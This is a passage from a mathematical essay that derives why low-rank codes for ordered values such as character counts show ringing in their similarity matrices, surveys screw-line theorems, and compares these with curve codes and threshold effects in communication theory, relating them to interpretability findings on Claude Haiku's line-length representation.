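Here is one concrete code of this kind. Take 150 coordinates arranged in a ring. Give each value a block of 15 consecutive coordinates, each set to 1/√15, with zeros everywhere else, and move the block along by one coordinate for each successive value. Two values a distance d apart then share 15 − d coordinates, so their inner product is

f(d) = 1 − d/15 for d up to 15, and 0 beyond

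This similarity profile is a triangle. Every vector has length 1, neighbours have a similarity of 0.93, and vectors for values 15 or more apart are perpendicular. Distance is the shorter way round the circle, so it is at most 75.

The similarity matrix X has f(i − j) in row i and column j. It is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front.

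### Why the modes are waves

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. For a circulant matrix, the eigenvectors are waves. To see this, multiply X by the wave cos(2πmj/150), which completes m cycles around the circle. Entry i of the result is the sum, over all shifts d, of

f(d) × cos(2πm(i + d)/150)

Expanding the cosine gives one part proportional to cos(2πmi/150) and another proportional to sin(2πmi/150). Because f is the same for shifts of +d and −d, the sine parts cancel in pairs. What remains is the original wave multiplied by

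λ_m = the sum over all shifts d of f(d) × cos(2πmd/150)

The same calculation works for sine waves and gives the same factor. So the eigenvectors of X are the Fourier modes, and its eigenvalues are the Fourier coefficients of the similarity profile. This holds for any profile that depends only on distance around the circle, because the calculation doesn't depend on the profile being triangular.

For the triangle, the sum has a closed form:

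λ_m = (1/15) × [sin(πm/10) / sin(πm/150)]²

with λ₀ = 15 for the constant mode. The next values are λ₁ = 14.5, λ₂ = 13.1, λ₃ = 11.1, λ₄ = 8.6 and λ₅ = 6.1. None of them is negative, as must be the case for a table of inner products.

### Why the best approximation drops the fast waves

The matrix X is a sum of terms, one per eigenvector, each weighted by its eigenvalue. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the rank-k matrix with the smallest total squared difference from X keeps the k terms with the largest eigenvalues. That difference equals the sum of the squares of the discarded eigenvalues. In their appendix, Gurnee and colleagues use this result to find the best k-dimensional version of the code, whose vectors are the original ones projected onto the top k eigenvectors.

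In the example, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, so keeping the top five acts as a low-pass filter. It keeps the constant and the waves with one and two cycles, and removes everything faster. This ordering depends on the profile, and slower waves don't always have larger eigenvalues. The triangle's eigenvalues fall steadily up to nine cycles, reach zero at ten and then rise a little, so beyond rank 17 the best approximation skips some frequencies and keeps faster ones.

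On a circle, each frequency above zero except the highest has a cosine and a sine with equal eigenvalues, so keeping one without the other would be arbitrary. The natural ranks are therefore odd, because they count the constant plus some number of pairs. PCA usually subtracts the average vector first, which removes the constant and leaves only pairs.

### Rank 5, worked through

After the cut to rank 5, the similarity of two values a distance d apart is

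(1/150) × (15 + 29.0 cos θ + 26.3 cos 2θ), where θ = 2πd/150

At distance 0 this equals 0.47, so each vector has lost about half of its squared length. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which also equals the sum of its eigenvalues. Here the five modes keep 70.3 of the original 150, or 47%. They keep 66% of the sum of squared entries, the quantity that the theorem maximises. Dividing by the value at distance 0 turns the inner products into cosine similarities:

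0.213 + 0.413 cos θ + 0.374 cos 2θ

The low-rank similarity starts at 1 and is still 0.66 at distance 15, where the original similarity was already zero. It crosses zero near distance 31, falls to −0.22 near 44, crosses zero again near 60, and rises to 0.17 at 75, the far side of the circle.

The weights are close to the 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 of the five-coordinate curve in the first section. This curve comes from requiring a narrow band of similarity in five dimensions, whereas the earlier one was simply written down. The rippling is visible in a plot of the cos θ, sin θ and cos 2θ coordinates, which shows a circle that rises and falls twice on its way round, much like the curve Gurnee and colleagues found for token lengths.

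Rescaling the vectors after the cut doesn't cause the ringing. Requiring vectors of length 1 from the outset, and treating all values alike, gives the same best five modes with slightly more equal weights and a trough of −0.23.

Cutting the matrix to low rank produces ringing because it discards the fast waves. In the full matrix, the slow and fast waves cancel exactly outside the band. Without the fast waves, the slow ones still add up near distance 0, where all cosines are close to 1, but their sum alternates between positive and negative further away.

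### What rank and band width change

The next table repeats the calculation for other ranks and for triangles that reach zero at other distances. The trough is the lowest cosine similarity, and the rebound is the highest value after it.

| Distance where the triangle reaches zero | Rank | Share of trace kept | First zero crossing | Trough | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 29% | 50 | −0.32 at 75 | None |
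| 15 | 5 | 47% | 31 | −0.22 at 44 | +0.17 at 75 |
| 15 | 7 | 62% | 23 | −0.17 at 32 | +0.12 at 54 |
| 15 | 11 | 81% | 17 | −0.09 at 22 | +0.06 at 35 |
| 15 | 17 | 90% | 17 | −0.01 at 20 | +0.01 at 26 |
| 5 | 5 | 17% | 30 | −0.25 at 44 | +0.20 at 75 |
| 30 | 5 | 78% | 36 | −0.12 at 47 | +0.10 at 75 |
| 45 | 5 | 90% | 51 | −0.01 at 57 | +0.01 at 75 |

Adding dimensions brings the central peak closer to the width of the triangle and makes the ringing shallower. At rank 7 the similarity alternates more times than at rank 5, dipping below zero again on the far side of the circle, but each alternation is smaller. By rank 17 the ringing is almost gone.

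Widening the band at a fixed rank also removes the ringing, because five slow waves are enough to draw a broad triangle. Narrowing the band makes the ringing stronger, but only up to a point. When the band is very narrow, all the modes have nearly equal eigenvalues, and the cosine similarity at rank k approaches

sin(kθ/2) / (k sin(θ/2))

This expression first reaches zero at a distance of 150/k, so five modes can't produce a peak that crosses zero much before distance 30, however narrow the desired band is. Strong ringing therefore suggests that the desired band is narrower than the available dimensions can produce.

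### How close this is to the Gibbs phenomenon

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate "ringing" with the Gibbs phenomenon, in which a Fourier series cut off after finitely many terms overshoots near a jump in the function it approximates. Adding terms moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but its height stays at about 9% of the jump. The low-rank similarity matrix is also a truncated Fourier series, so it rings for the same reason.

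The triangle, however, has corners but no jump, so its ringing fades as the rank grows. No code can have a similarity profile that jumps at the edge of the band. Suppose the similarity were 1 up to distance 15 and 0 beyond. Then values 0 and 15 would have identical vectors, and so would 15 and 30. That would make the vectors for 0 and 30 identical too, but their similarity of 0 means they must be perpendicular.

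The code with one axis per value most resembles the Gibbs phenomenon, because its similarity drops from 1 to 0 between a value and its immediate neighbour. Keeping only the five slowest waves of its similarity matrix produces a trough of −0.25. With 51 waves, the trough moves inwards but is still about −0.21.

Engineers reduce Gibbs ringing by fading out the higher frequencies instead of cutting them off, and the same remedy works here. If we keep the same five modes but multiply the one-cycle pair by 2/3 and the two-cycle pair by 1/3, the cosine similarity falls smoothly from 1 and never goes below 0.02. The code still has rank 5 and is still a curve in the same five dimensions.

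The code is now blurrier. Similarity takes 24 steps to fall to one half, compared with 19 for the sharp cut, and the squared difference from the original matrix is 39% larger. The similarities therefore alternate in sign because the sharp cut requires the closest fit to a narrow band within five dimensions, not because of the five-dimensional limit alone.

### Values on an interval

Character counts run from 1 to 150, and the two ends are not neighbours as they would be on a circle. With the same triangular profile, every cell of X is still f(i − j), but the rows no longer wrap round. Rows in the middle of the range still sum to 15, but the first and last rows sum to 8 because they have neighbours on one side only. The constant vector is therefore no longer an eigenvector. The leading eigenvector is instead an arch that peaks in the middle, and the later ones are close to sine waves with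 two, three and more half-cycles across the range.

Away from the ends, the waves are nearly pure sines, since a value there has the same surroundings as on the circle. Near the ends, they deviate from pure sines. Their frequencies are also not whole numbers of half-cycles. Karkada and colleagues exactly solved the case in which similarity decays exponentially with distance.

The cut to low rank shortens the vectors for values near the ends much more than those in the middle, because the leading modes are all small near the ends. It also leaves vectors near the same end pointing in similar directions. If the five leading modes are approximated by sine waves, the similarity to a value in the middle first reaches zero roughly 28 steps away, while the similarity to a value at either end first reaches zero roughly 38 steps away. The bright diagonal in the heat map is therefore wider in both corners.

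The diagonal of Haiku's similarity matrix keeps broadening from low counts to high ones, rather than widening in this symmetrical way. The tuning curves of Haiku's features also broaden as the count rises. Neither the circle nor the interval version of the model produces this broadening, because both start from a profile that is the same everywhere. One would have to add it by hand, for example by making the desired band wider at higher counts.

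### Ringing as interference

Gurnee and colleagues also view the ringing as interference between features in superposition. Squeezing the features into a low-dimensional space widens the diagonal of the similarity matrix and produces the stripes beside it.

If 150 vectors of length 1 occupy k dimensions, they must overlap enough that their average squared similarity is at least 1/k. Their similarity matrix has at most k non-zero eigenvalues, which add up to 150, the sum of the diagonal. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is smallest when all k are equal, so it is at least 150²/k. This sum also equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. Dividing by the number of entries, 150², gives an average of at least 1/k.

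In five dimensions the average can't be lower than 0.2. It is 0.067 in the original triangular matrix and 0.2006 in the rescaled rank-5 version, almost exactly the minimum. Another code of unit vectors in five dimensions could distribute the interference differently, but it couldn't noticeably reduce the total.

Negative similarities leave more of each vector's length for the waves that distinguish one value from another. The constant mode can't distinguish values because its coordinate is the same for all of them. Its share of the code equals the average similarity over the whole table, counting signs, so negative similarities reduce it. The share is 0.21 for the ringing code and 0.35 for the faded version, which has no negative values.

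This also explains why the interference is regular. The values are ordered, and the desired similarity between any two depends only on the distance between them. The leftover overlap therefore also depends only on distance, and appears in the similarity matrix as stripes parallel to the diagonal. Random directions in a small space would overlap too, but with signs in no particular order.

### Two comparisons with Haiku

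If Haiku's curve resembled the one in the toy model, sines and cosines of the character count should describe it well. Gurnee and colleagues compared a Fourier description of the curve with PCA, which captures the most variance possible for a given number of directions. The Fourier components explain at most 10% less variance than an equal number of principal components. The researchers call this quite close, given that evenly spaced waves don't account for dilation.

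The result is consistent with the derivation, but also with other explanations. A few slow waves will fit any code fairly well if it changes smoothly with the count and has roughly even spacing, and a later section shows how generally PCA produces sinusoids. The toy model more specifically predicts how much of the variance each frequency should have, and the total variance explained by a given number of components doesn't test that.

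The change from layer to layer is a better test. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for the character count after each layer from 0 to 3 and computed the cosine similarities among the probes' weight vectors. In slices through the similarity matrices at counts of 30, 60, 90 and 120, the central peak became narrower and the secondary peaks higher with each layer. The researchers attribute the sharpening to repeated counting by attention heads, which improves the estimate of the count, and note that the model predicts more pronounced ringing when the peak is sharper.

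The table above refines that prediction by separating two ways to sharpen the central peak, which have opposite effects on the ringing. If the desired band narrows while the rank stays at 5, the rebound grows, from 0.10 to 0.17 when the triangle's reach shrinks from 30 to 15. If the band stays the same and the number of dimensions grows from 5 to 7 to 11, the rebound shrinks from 0.17 to 0.12 to 0.06. In Haiku, the rings rose as the peak narrowed, which fits a narrowing band in a roughly fixed number of dimensions better than a steady addition of dimensions.

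This reading is tentative because the slices come from probe weights, which depend on how the researchers trained the probes as well as on the activations. The measurement also covers four layers of one model, and the number of dimensions in use could have changed from one layer to the next. A direct test would measure the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix and the height of the rings after each layer.

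### The assumptions behind the optimum

The derivation assumes a band of similarity and a squared-error criterion, neither of which comes from Haiku's training. The training loss does not involve a similarity matrix, and nobody has derived the triangular band, or any other band, from it. The theorem establishes that if a network's task required these similarities and penalized squared deviations from them, a ringing code would be the best possible code in k dimensions. Whether either condition holds is an empirical question.

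The band is the easier of the two assumptions to defend. Any similarity profile that depends only on distance produces wave-shaped modes, so its exact shape has little effect on them, although its width strongly affects the amount of ringing. One can also take the profile from data, as Karkada and colleagues do with text statistics.

Squared error is harder to justify, because it treats every pair of values as equally important and penalises positive and negative errors of the same size equally. In the worked example, 81% of the matrix entries are zeros outside the band, so minimising squared error depends heavily on keeping distant values perpendicular. A similarity of −0.2 between distant values is penalised as much as one of +0.2, but the two affect the boundary heads differently, because the softmax gives a distant value with a negative score even less weight than one with a score of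 zero.

Changing the criterion can change the answer completely. *Subzero matrix completion for sparse data analysis* (2026) studies low-rank matrices that match a given table only after every negative entry has been replaced by zero. It proves that rank 3 or less is then enough to reproduce even the identity matrix, the similarity matrix of a code with one axis per value, at any size. For 150 values on a circle, one such matrix has the entries

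(cos θ − cos 2.4°) / (1 − cos 2.4°)

where θ is the angle between the two values and 2.4° is the angle between neighbours. This is 1 on the diagonal, 0 for immediate neighbours and negative for all other pairs, so setting negative entries to zero leaves the identity matrix. By the squared-error criterion it would be a terrible approximation, since its entry for values on opposite sides of the circle is about −2,280. It also can't be the similarity matrix of a single set of vectors, because its constant term is negative. But it could describe how one set of vectors responds to a separate set of readout directions, followed by a threshold.

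Transformers often use thresholds and softmaxes, so some later computations may tolerate large negative overlaps. Noise and limits on vector length make a solution as extreme as the rank-3 matrix less likely, for the same reason that a circle left such a small margin in the previous section. A derivation from the training loss would have to determine how much each of these factors matters, and could give a different balance between narrow peaks, negative overlaps and the number of dimensions.

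## Curves that a rotation can slide along themselves

The toy model in the previous section assumes that the similarity of two values depends only on how far apart they are. Around 1940, mathematicians identified which curves have this property exactly, without assuming a narrow band of similarity or a cut to low rank. Their answer also helps explain when a single linear map can add a constant to an encoded value, as Haiku's boundary heads approximately do.

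### The ordinary helix

A helix winds around an axis while climbing at a steady rate. With radius r, turning angle ω per unit of t, and climb c per unit of t, its points are

x(t) = (r cos ωt, r sin ωt, ct)

Take two points whose parameters differ by t. The circular part contributes 2r²(1 − cos ωt) to their squared distance, and the climb contributes c²t². Because 1 − cos a equals 2 sin²(a/2), the total is

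4r² sin²(ωt/2) + c²t²

Only the gap t appears in this formula, so two points whose t values differ by ten are the same distance apart anywhere on the helix. This is because a rigid motion slides the helix along itself. Rotating the whole space about the axis by ωs and moving it up by cs carries every point x(t) to x(t + s), just as a bolt turns in its nut. *Analytic theories around the simplest screw* (Suzuki, 2023) uses the case r = ω = c = 1 as a guiding example for the general theory.

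Most curves cannot be slid along themselves by a rigid motion. A parabola, for example, bends most sharply at its vertex, so a rigid motion that moves the vertex to another point of the curve cannot keep the whole parabola on itself.

### The theorem on screw lines

A screw line is a continuous curve on which the distance between two points depends only on the difference of their parameters. The curve may lie in a Hilbert space, which is Euclidean space with possibly infinitely many dimensions. A theorem by von Neumann and Schoenberg (1941), in *Fourier integrals and metric geometry*, identifies all such curves by their distances. As Kar and Karnick (2013) restate it in *On Translation Invariant Kernels and Screw Functions*, the squared distance at gap t must have the form

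F(t)² = ∫₀^∞ (sin²(tu)/u²) dγ(u)

where γ never decreases and the integral of 1/u² dγ(u) from 1 to infinity is finite. Every such γ also gives a screw line. Von Neumann and Schoenberg called the distance F a screw function.

The measure γ specifies the curve's frequencies and radii. A jump of m in γ at some u > 0 contributes (m/u²) sin²(tu), the squared distance on a circle with ω = 2u and radius √m/(2u). At u = 0, the ratio sin²(tu)/u² becomes t², so a jump of m contributes mt², the squared distance travelled along a straight line at speed √m. In both cases, m is the squared speed of that part of the motion, so γ describes how the curve's squared speed is split among frequencies. Where γ rises smoothly, the curve combines infinitely many circles of vanishing size.

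For example, *A panorama of positivity* (Belton, Guillot and colleagues, 2018) considers the squared distance t² + sin² t, for which γ has jumps of 1 at u = 0 and u = 1. The curve is a helix of radius ½ that climbs at rate 1 and makes two turns as t advances by 2π.

Every γ on the list gives a screw line. If each circle lies in its own plane, perpendicular to the others, the squared distances add by Pythagoras. The condition on γ keeps the sum of the squared radii finite at high frequencies. If that sum were infinite, the points would be infinitely far apart. It is harder to show that there are no other screw lines. Belton and colleagues recount that von Neumann did this with Stone's theorem, which breaks a continuous family of rotations in Hilbert space into frequencies.

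### The Wiener spiral

Kolmogorov had studied the same curves in 1940, starting from the motions that carry a curve into itself. One of his examples was the Wiener spiral, in which the squared distance between two points whose parameters differ by t is |t|. It is named after the Wiener process, the standard model of Brownian motion, in which the mean squared displacement over a time t is proportional to t.

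In a version for whole numbers, each step goes along a new axis, perpendicular to all earlier ones. The count 42, for example, is the vector with 1 in its first 42 coordinates and 0 in the rest. Two counts differ in one coordinate for each step between them, so their squared distance equals the number of steps.

The Wiener spiral does the same at every scale. Its γ rises at the constant rate 2/π, so every frequency contributes equally to the squared speed. The total squared speed is infinite, and so is the length of any stretch of the curve. If you cut an interval of length 1 in t into N equal steps, each chord is 1/√N long, and the chords add up to √N. Belton and colleagues also report Schoenberg's result that squared distance can grow as the gap in t raised to any power between 0 and 2. The Wiener spiral is the case of power 1, and power 2 gives the straight line.

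| Curve | Squared distance at gap t ≥ 0 | Frequencies | Dimensions | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | c²t² | Zero only | 1 | No |
| Circle | 4r² sin²(ωt/2) | One | 2 | Yes |
| Helix | The sum of the two above | Zero and one other | 3 | No |
| K Fourier pairs | A sum of K circle terms | K | 2K | Yes |
| Wiener spiral | t | All, equally | Infinite | No |

### From distances to inner products

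Attention heads compare vectors by inner products, so a similar result for inner products is more directly relevant to them. A function K is positive definite if, for any list of values tᵢ, the numbers K(tᵢ − tⱼ) are the inner products of some list of vectors. Bochner's theorem, from 1933, is that the continuous positive definite functions are exactly the sums or integrals of cosines with non-negative weights and a finite total. For 150 values on a circle, the corresponding fact is that a circulant similarity matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

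Kar and Karnick derive Bochner's theorem from the theorem on screw lines. If the inner product K(t) depends only on the gap t, so does the squared distance, because it equals 2K(0) − 2K(t). The squared distance is also bounded, so the sum of all the squared radii is finite. We can then split each sin² term into a constant minus a cosine.

The theorem on screw lines can't be derived from Bochner's in the same way, because shift symmetry in the inner products is a stricter requirement than shift symmetry in the distances. It gives every vector the same length and so rules out a straight component. On a straight line through the origin, for example, the distance between the points for s and t depends only on the gap between s and t, but their inner product is proportional to s × t.

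### What a finite number of dimensions forces

In a finite number of dimensions, a screw line can contain only finitely many circles. Tingley (1985) gives a proof in *Metric Transformations of the Real Line* that needs only linear algebra:

1. Moving every point x(t) to x(t + s) preserves all distances within the curve. If the curve spans the space, exactly one rigid motion of the whole space, T_s, does this.
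2. Shifting by s and then by r is the same as shifting by s + r. The motions therefore combine by addition, and their order doesn't matter.
3. Each motion has the form T_s(x) = U_s x + b_s, where U_s preserves lengths and b_s is a fixed vector. Because the U_s combine in the same way, the space divides into perpendicular planes, each of which U_s rotates by its own angle, and a remainder that U_s leaves alone.
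4. Within the planes, a suitable choice of origin removes b_s for all shifts at once, so the curve goes round a circle in each plane. In the remainder, the curve can only move by translation.
5. The angles and translations add when shifts add. If the curve is continuous, they must be proportional to s.

With suitable axes, the curve is therefore

x(t) = (A₁ cos k₁t, A₁ sin k₁t, …, A_m cos k_m t, A_m sin k_m t, ct)

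The translation has a single direction, so the straight component uses at most one dimension. A screw line has this component exactly when it spans an odd number of dimensions. If the curve stays bounded for all real t, then c = 0 and only Fourier pairs remain.

Because a count takes only whole-number values, a coordinate may also switch between +A and −A at every step. This is a wave at the highest frequency that whole numbers can represent, and it has no sine partner.

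Haiku's six components would fit three Fourier pairs, but the number of components depends on the chosen variance cutoff, so it is weak evidence that the dimension is even.

If a screw line ever crosses itself, it must repeat forever. When two points on it coincide, every other pair of points separated by the same gap along the curve must coincide too. All the frequencies are then whole multiples of one base frequency. Curves with other combinations of frequencies never repeat exactly, which gives codes with several periods, such as those of grid cells in the brain, a much longer usable range.

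The cosine formula also implies that a bounded code with exact shift symmetry in a finite number of dimensions must ring. Measured from the centre of its circles, the inner product at gap t is

A₁² cos k₁t + … + A_m² cos k_m t

This is positive at t = 0, but its average over a long range is zero, so it must become negative somewhere. It also returns arbitrarily close to its starting value if t goes far enough. The similarity for the faded code in the previous section never fell below 0.02 because that code had a large constant coordinate. Without that coordinate, the lowest similarity is −0.50.

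Ringing therefore doesn't depend on a narrow band or squared error, provided the range is long enough. These assumptions are still needed to explain how soon it appears. Shift symmetry doesn't determine the frequencies or radii, and if all the frequencies are low, a code for 150 values might not have any negative similarities.

### Adding a constant with one linear map

For a single Fourier pair, the angle-addition formulas give

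cos ω(t + s) = cos ωs · cos ωt − sin ωs · sin ωt

sin ω(t + s) = sin ωs · cos ωt + cos ωs · sin ωt

The weights cos ωs and sin ωs depend only on the shift s, so the same rotation adds s to every value. In the five-coordinate curve from the first section, adding eight characters turns one pair of coordinates by 9.7° and the other by 19.3°. This takes the vector for 42 to the one for 50, and the vector for 100 to the one for 108. A network can therefore add eight with fixed weights, without first working out the count.

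A rotation can't slide a generic wiggly curve in six dimensions along itself. A matrix that adds 1 must send each of the first 149 vectors to the next one, which imposes 894 equations on its 36 entries. A solution exists only if the vectors are related in some special way.

As with Fourier pairs, a linear map can shift the parabola (1, t, t²) along itself, because for a fixed shift s, (t + s)² = t² + 2st + s² is a weighted sum of the parabola's coordinates. This map stretches space, so it isn't a rigid motion. An attention head could use the parabola to compare a count i with a line width k. The score −(i + s − k)² expands into products of coordinates from the parabolas for i and k, is highest at k = i + s, and has no ripples.

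If a curve in a finite number of dimensions has a linear shift map and stays bounded over the whole line, it must consist of Fourier pairs, possibly with circles stretched into ellipses. But character counts cover a limited range, and a parabola is also bounded over that range, so boundedness alone does not rule it out. The argument against a parabola is that its vectors grow with the square of the range and normalisation would distort them. The offset in Haiku's boundary heads is therefore evidence for a curve with an approximately linear shift map, but it does not by itself establish that the curve consists of Fourier pairs.

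### Where the symmetry breaks

Haiku's tuning curves widen as the count rises, so the representations of two low counts differ more than those of two high counts the same distance apart. This dilation rules out exact shift symmetry in the count. The curve may still be a screw line, with the count moving along it at an uneven pace. A rotation would then add a constant to some rescaled version of the count. If the scale were logarithmic, the rotation that takes 42 to 50 would also take 21 to 25 and 126 to 150. A head tuned to detect eight remaining characters on a 50-character line would respond at 24 remaining on a 150-character line. Measuring how much the heads' offsets drift between narrow and wide text would show how far Haiku's code departs from an even pace.

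The dilation may also come partly from averaging. If the model's estimate becomes less accurate at higher counts, averaging over tokens shrinks the fast waves more at those counts. Even if every token lay on an exact screw line, the circles in the mean vectors would then have changing radii, which no rigid motion can reproduce.

Krein introduced the term screw arc for a curve that has the symmetry on an interval, wherever both the original and the shifted points are defined. Tingley proves that in finite-dimensional space such an arc extends to the whole line in exactly one way, without using any further dimensions. Every such arc is therefore a piece of a curve built from circles and perhaps a straight line, so end points don't permit new kinds of symmetric curve. But a bounded arc can include the straight part, whereas a bounded curve defined on the whole line can't.

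Suzuki explains that in infinitely many dimensions, an extension always exists but need not be unique. The code that adds a 1 with each step can be extended in more than one way because it uses as many dimensions as it has steps. After count 150, it could continue along new axes forever, or it could switch the coordinates back to 0 in their original order and return to its starting point after 300 steps. In both continuations, distances depend only on the gap.

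End points affect which code best fits a desired similarity matrix. On an interval, the low-rank approximation in the previous section shortens the vectors near both ends, so no rotation can map the vector for an end value to the vector for a middle value. The closest low-rank fit is therefore not exactly shift-symmetric.

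## Curve codes in communication theory and their sudden failure under noise

Shift symmetry doesn't determine how fast a curve should turn in each plane. Communication engineers have a theory for choosing these speeds, because they use the same kinds of curves to send a single measurement, such as a temperature, over a noisy channel. The transmitter turns the measurement x into n voltages and sends them one after another. The voltages are the coordinates of a point that traces a curve in n-dimensional space as x varies. Noise moves the point off the curve, and the receiver has to estimate x from the displaced point.

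Kotel'nikov's (1947) doctoral thesis, *The Theory of Optimum Noise Immunity*, treated weak and strong noise in separate chapters. Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, explained geometrically why the two have such different effects. Engineers now call curve codes Shannon–Kotel'nikov mappings, which Floor and Ramstad (2009), in *Shannon-Kotel'nikov Mappings for Analog Point-to-Point Communications*, define as continuous or piecewise continuous maps from source values directly to channel values. They are a form of joint source-channel coding, which combines compressing a message with protecting it against noise, two steps that digital systems keep separate. Separating the steps loses no performance if delay is unlimited, but a direct map can do better when delay is limited.

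### Stretching the curve reduces the local error

Let v(x) be the transmitted point, and suppose the channel adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. The most likely x is then the one whose point v(x) lies closest to the received point. If the noise is weak, only a short piece of the curve matters, and that piece is nearly straight:

v(x + ε) ≈ v(x) + ε v′(x)

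The receiver in effect drops a perpendicular from the received point onto this straight piece. That removes all the noise except the part that points along the curve, which has standard deviation σ whatever the number of dimensions. The point moves a distance |v′(x)| per unit of x, so a displacement of σ along the curve changes the estimate by

σ / |v′(x)|

This is the local error, and |v′(x)| is the speed of the curve. Doubling the speed halves the error. Floor and Ramstad point out that bending the curve without stretching it doesn't change the local error. The squared speed divided by σ² is the Fisher information, which neuroscientists use to analyse place cells.

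Extra dimensions don't help by themselves either. Shannon's example is double-sideband radio, which doubles the number of coordinates by sending each one twice. If the total energy is fixed, each copy has to be smaller, so the curve ends up exactly as long as before.

When x runs from 0 to 1 at constant speed, the speed equals the total length L of the curve, and the local error is σ/L. Merhav (2010) concludes in *Threshold Effects in Parameter Estimation as Phase Transitions in Statistical Mechanics* that the curve should be as long as possible when noise is weak. But limited transmitter power confines the curve to a sphere. On a sphere of radius 1, a plain circle has a length of 2π, and a much longer curve has to wind across the surface.

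### A long curve has to pass close to itself

Imagine a tube of radius r around the curve. If no two stretches of the tube overlap, noise smaller than r can't bring the point closer to a distant stretch of the curve than to its own. The tube's volume is L times the volume of an (n − 1)-dimensional ball of radius r, and the whole tube has to fit inside a ball of radius 1 + r. Writing κₙ for the volume of the n-dimensional unit ball, this gives

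L ≤ κₙ(1 + r)ⁿ / (κₙ₋₁ rⁿ⁻¹)

Any required clearance r therefore sets a maximum length for the curve. In *Low-Latency Joint Source-Channel Coding with Multiple Constant Curvature Curves*, Buvarp and Werner (2026) measure how well a curve uses its space by the share of the ball that the tube fills.

The bound also determines how much precision n dimensions can provide. If the clearance must be a few times σ, the longest curve has length L proportional to 1/σⁿ⁻¹, so its local error σ/L is proportional to σⁿ. In four dimensions, halving the noise could reduce the error sixteenfold. But this requires switching to a longer curve with tighter folds, because halving the noise on a fixed smooth curve only halves the local error.

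Taherzadeh and Khandani (2008), in *Robust Joint Source-Channel Coding for Delay-Limited Applications*, prove nearly the same scaling for one family of codes, whose mean squared error is proportional to σ²ⁿ times a power of the logarithm of 1/σ. The logarithm fits the tube argument. As the local error shrinks, far errors have to become rarer too, so the clearance has to grow slowly relative to σ.

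If the noise exceeds the clearance, the received point can land nearer to another fold. The receiver then reports a value of x from a distant part of the curve. Engineers call this an anomalous error, but we will call it a far error. Shannon called the breakdown a threshold effect, because the message has very little distortion up to a critical noise level and is badly distorted above it.

### Two frequencies in four dimensions

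A code from the family that Taherzadeh and Khandani describe makes both kinds of error easy to calculate. Let x run from 0 to 1, with the two ends joined, and transmit

v(x) = (1/√2) × (cos 2πx, sin 2πx, cos 16πx, sin 16πx)

This is a unit vector made of two equal Fourier pairs. As x covers its range, the slow pair goes round once and the fast pair goes round eight times. The length formula that Buvarp and Werner give for Fourier pairs, 2π times the square root of the sum of each squared frequency times its squared radius, yields

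L = 2π√((1 + 64)/2) = 35.8

This is 5.7 times the length of the plain circle, so the local error is 5.7 times smaller.

The squared distance between two points whose x values differ by δ is 2 − cos 2πδ − cos 16πδ. At δ = 1/8, the fast pair has returned to its starting point and the slow pair has turned by only 45°, so the squared distance is 2 − 0.707 − 1 = 0.293 and the points are 0.541 apart. The distance reaches its local minimum of 0.538 at δ = 0.123. Noise therefore has to push the point about 0.27, half that distance, towards a neighbouring fold before the receiver makes a far error.

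The fast pair narrows x to eight precise candidates, spaced 1/8 apart, and the slow pair determines which one is correct. The choice is wrong if the slow pair's angle is off by more than about 22.5°. This almost never happens with noise of 0.05 per coordinate, which typically shifts the angle by 4°, but it happens often with noise of 0.2, which typically shifts it by 16°.

The table compares this code with the plain circle and with a gentler code that also has four dimensions. The gentler code uses frequencies 1 and 2 with radii of 0.816 and 0.577. Buvarp and Werner report that these radii pack the tube most densely for those frequencies. The gentler code is only 1.4 times as long as the circle, but its folds are 1.63 apart. Typical error is the root mean square error in x, including far errors.

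| Noise per coordinate | Chance of a far error (frequencies 1 and 8) | Typical error, 1 and 8 | Typical error, 1 and 2 | Typical error, circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 13 million | 0.0014 | 0.0056 | 0.0080 |
| 0.075 | 0.03% | 0.0031 | 0.0084 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| 0.15 | 7% | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| 0.2 | 18% | 0.053 | 0.023 | 0.032 |

At noise of 0.05, the long curve is by far the best of the three. At 0.2, its local error is still only 0.0056, but it is the worst of the three because nearly a fifth of its estimates are off by about an eighth of the range. On a scale of 150 character counts, that is an error of 18 or 19 characters.

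### Why far errors set in so quickly

The local error grows in proportion to the noise σ. A far error occurs when a Gaussian variable exceeds half the gap Δ between folds, and its probability changes roughly as exp(−Δ²/8σ²). Because σ appears in the exponent, raising it from 0.05 to 0.1 doubles the local error but makes a far error about 95,000 times as likely.

Even so, the four-dimensional code fails over a range of noise levels. Its far errors go from rare to common as the noise grows from about 0.1 to 0.2. Merhav shows that the failure becomes abrupt only when the number of places to jump to is enormous.

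His main example encodes x as the arrival time of a short rectangular pulse. The similarity between the vectors for two arrival times falls linearly to zero as the times move apart, giving the same triangular profile as the block code used earlier to derive ringing. Times more than one pulse width apart have perpendicular vectors, so the code behaves like K separate positions, each with a vector of length A along its own axis.

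The receiver takes the inner product of the received vector with each of the K directions and picks the highest. The correct position scores about A. Each wrong position scores pure noise with standard deviation σ, and the highest of K such scores is about σ√(2 ln K). The receiver therefore fails when

A < σ√(2 ln K)

For 150 positions, the critical length is about 3.2σ. The correct score fluctuates by σ, nearly a third of that length, so the change from success to failure happens over a wide range of noise levels. Shrinking the fluctuation to 3% of the critical length would require the number of positions, K, to have more than 200 digits. In Merhav's analysis, K grows exponentially with the duration of the signal, which requires unlimited bandwidth. He finds that performance declines gradually when the bandwidth is fixed.

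In the unlimited case, the failure is mathematically a phase transition, like the freezing of a liquid. Merhav relates it to the random energy model, which physicists use for disordered magnets. Across the threshold, the correct probability distribution over x, given the received signal, changes from a single narrow peak at the true value to exponentially many spikes scattered over the whole range.

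The best design stays well below this threshold. Adding positions makes each one narrower and reduces the local error, but it also makes far errors more likely. In Merhav's analysis, the total squared error is lowest when the number of positions K is roughly the sixth root of its critical value. If the code broke down at a million positions, the best number would be about ten. This result describes growth rates and ignores constant factors, so it is only a rough guide for short codes.

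### One curve can't suit every noise level

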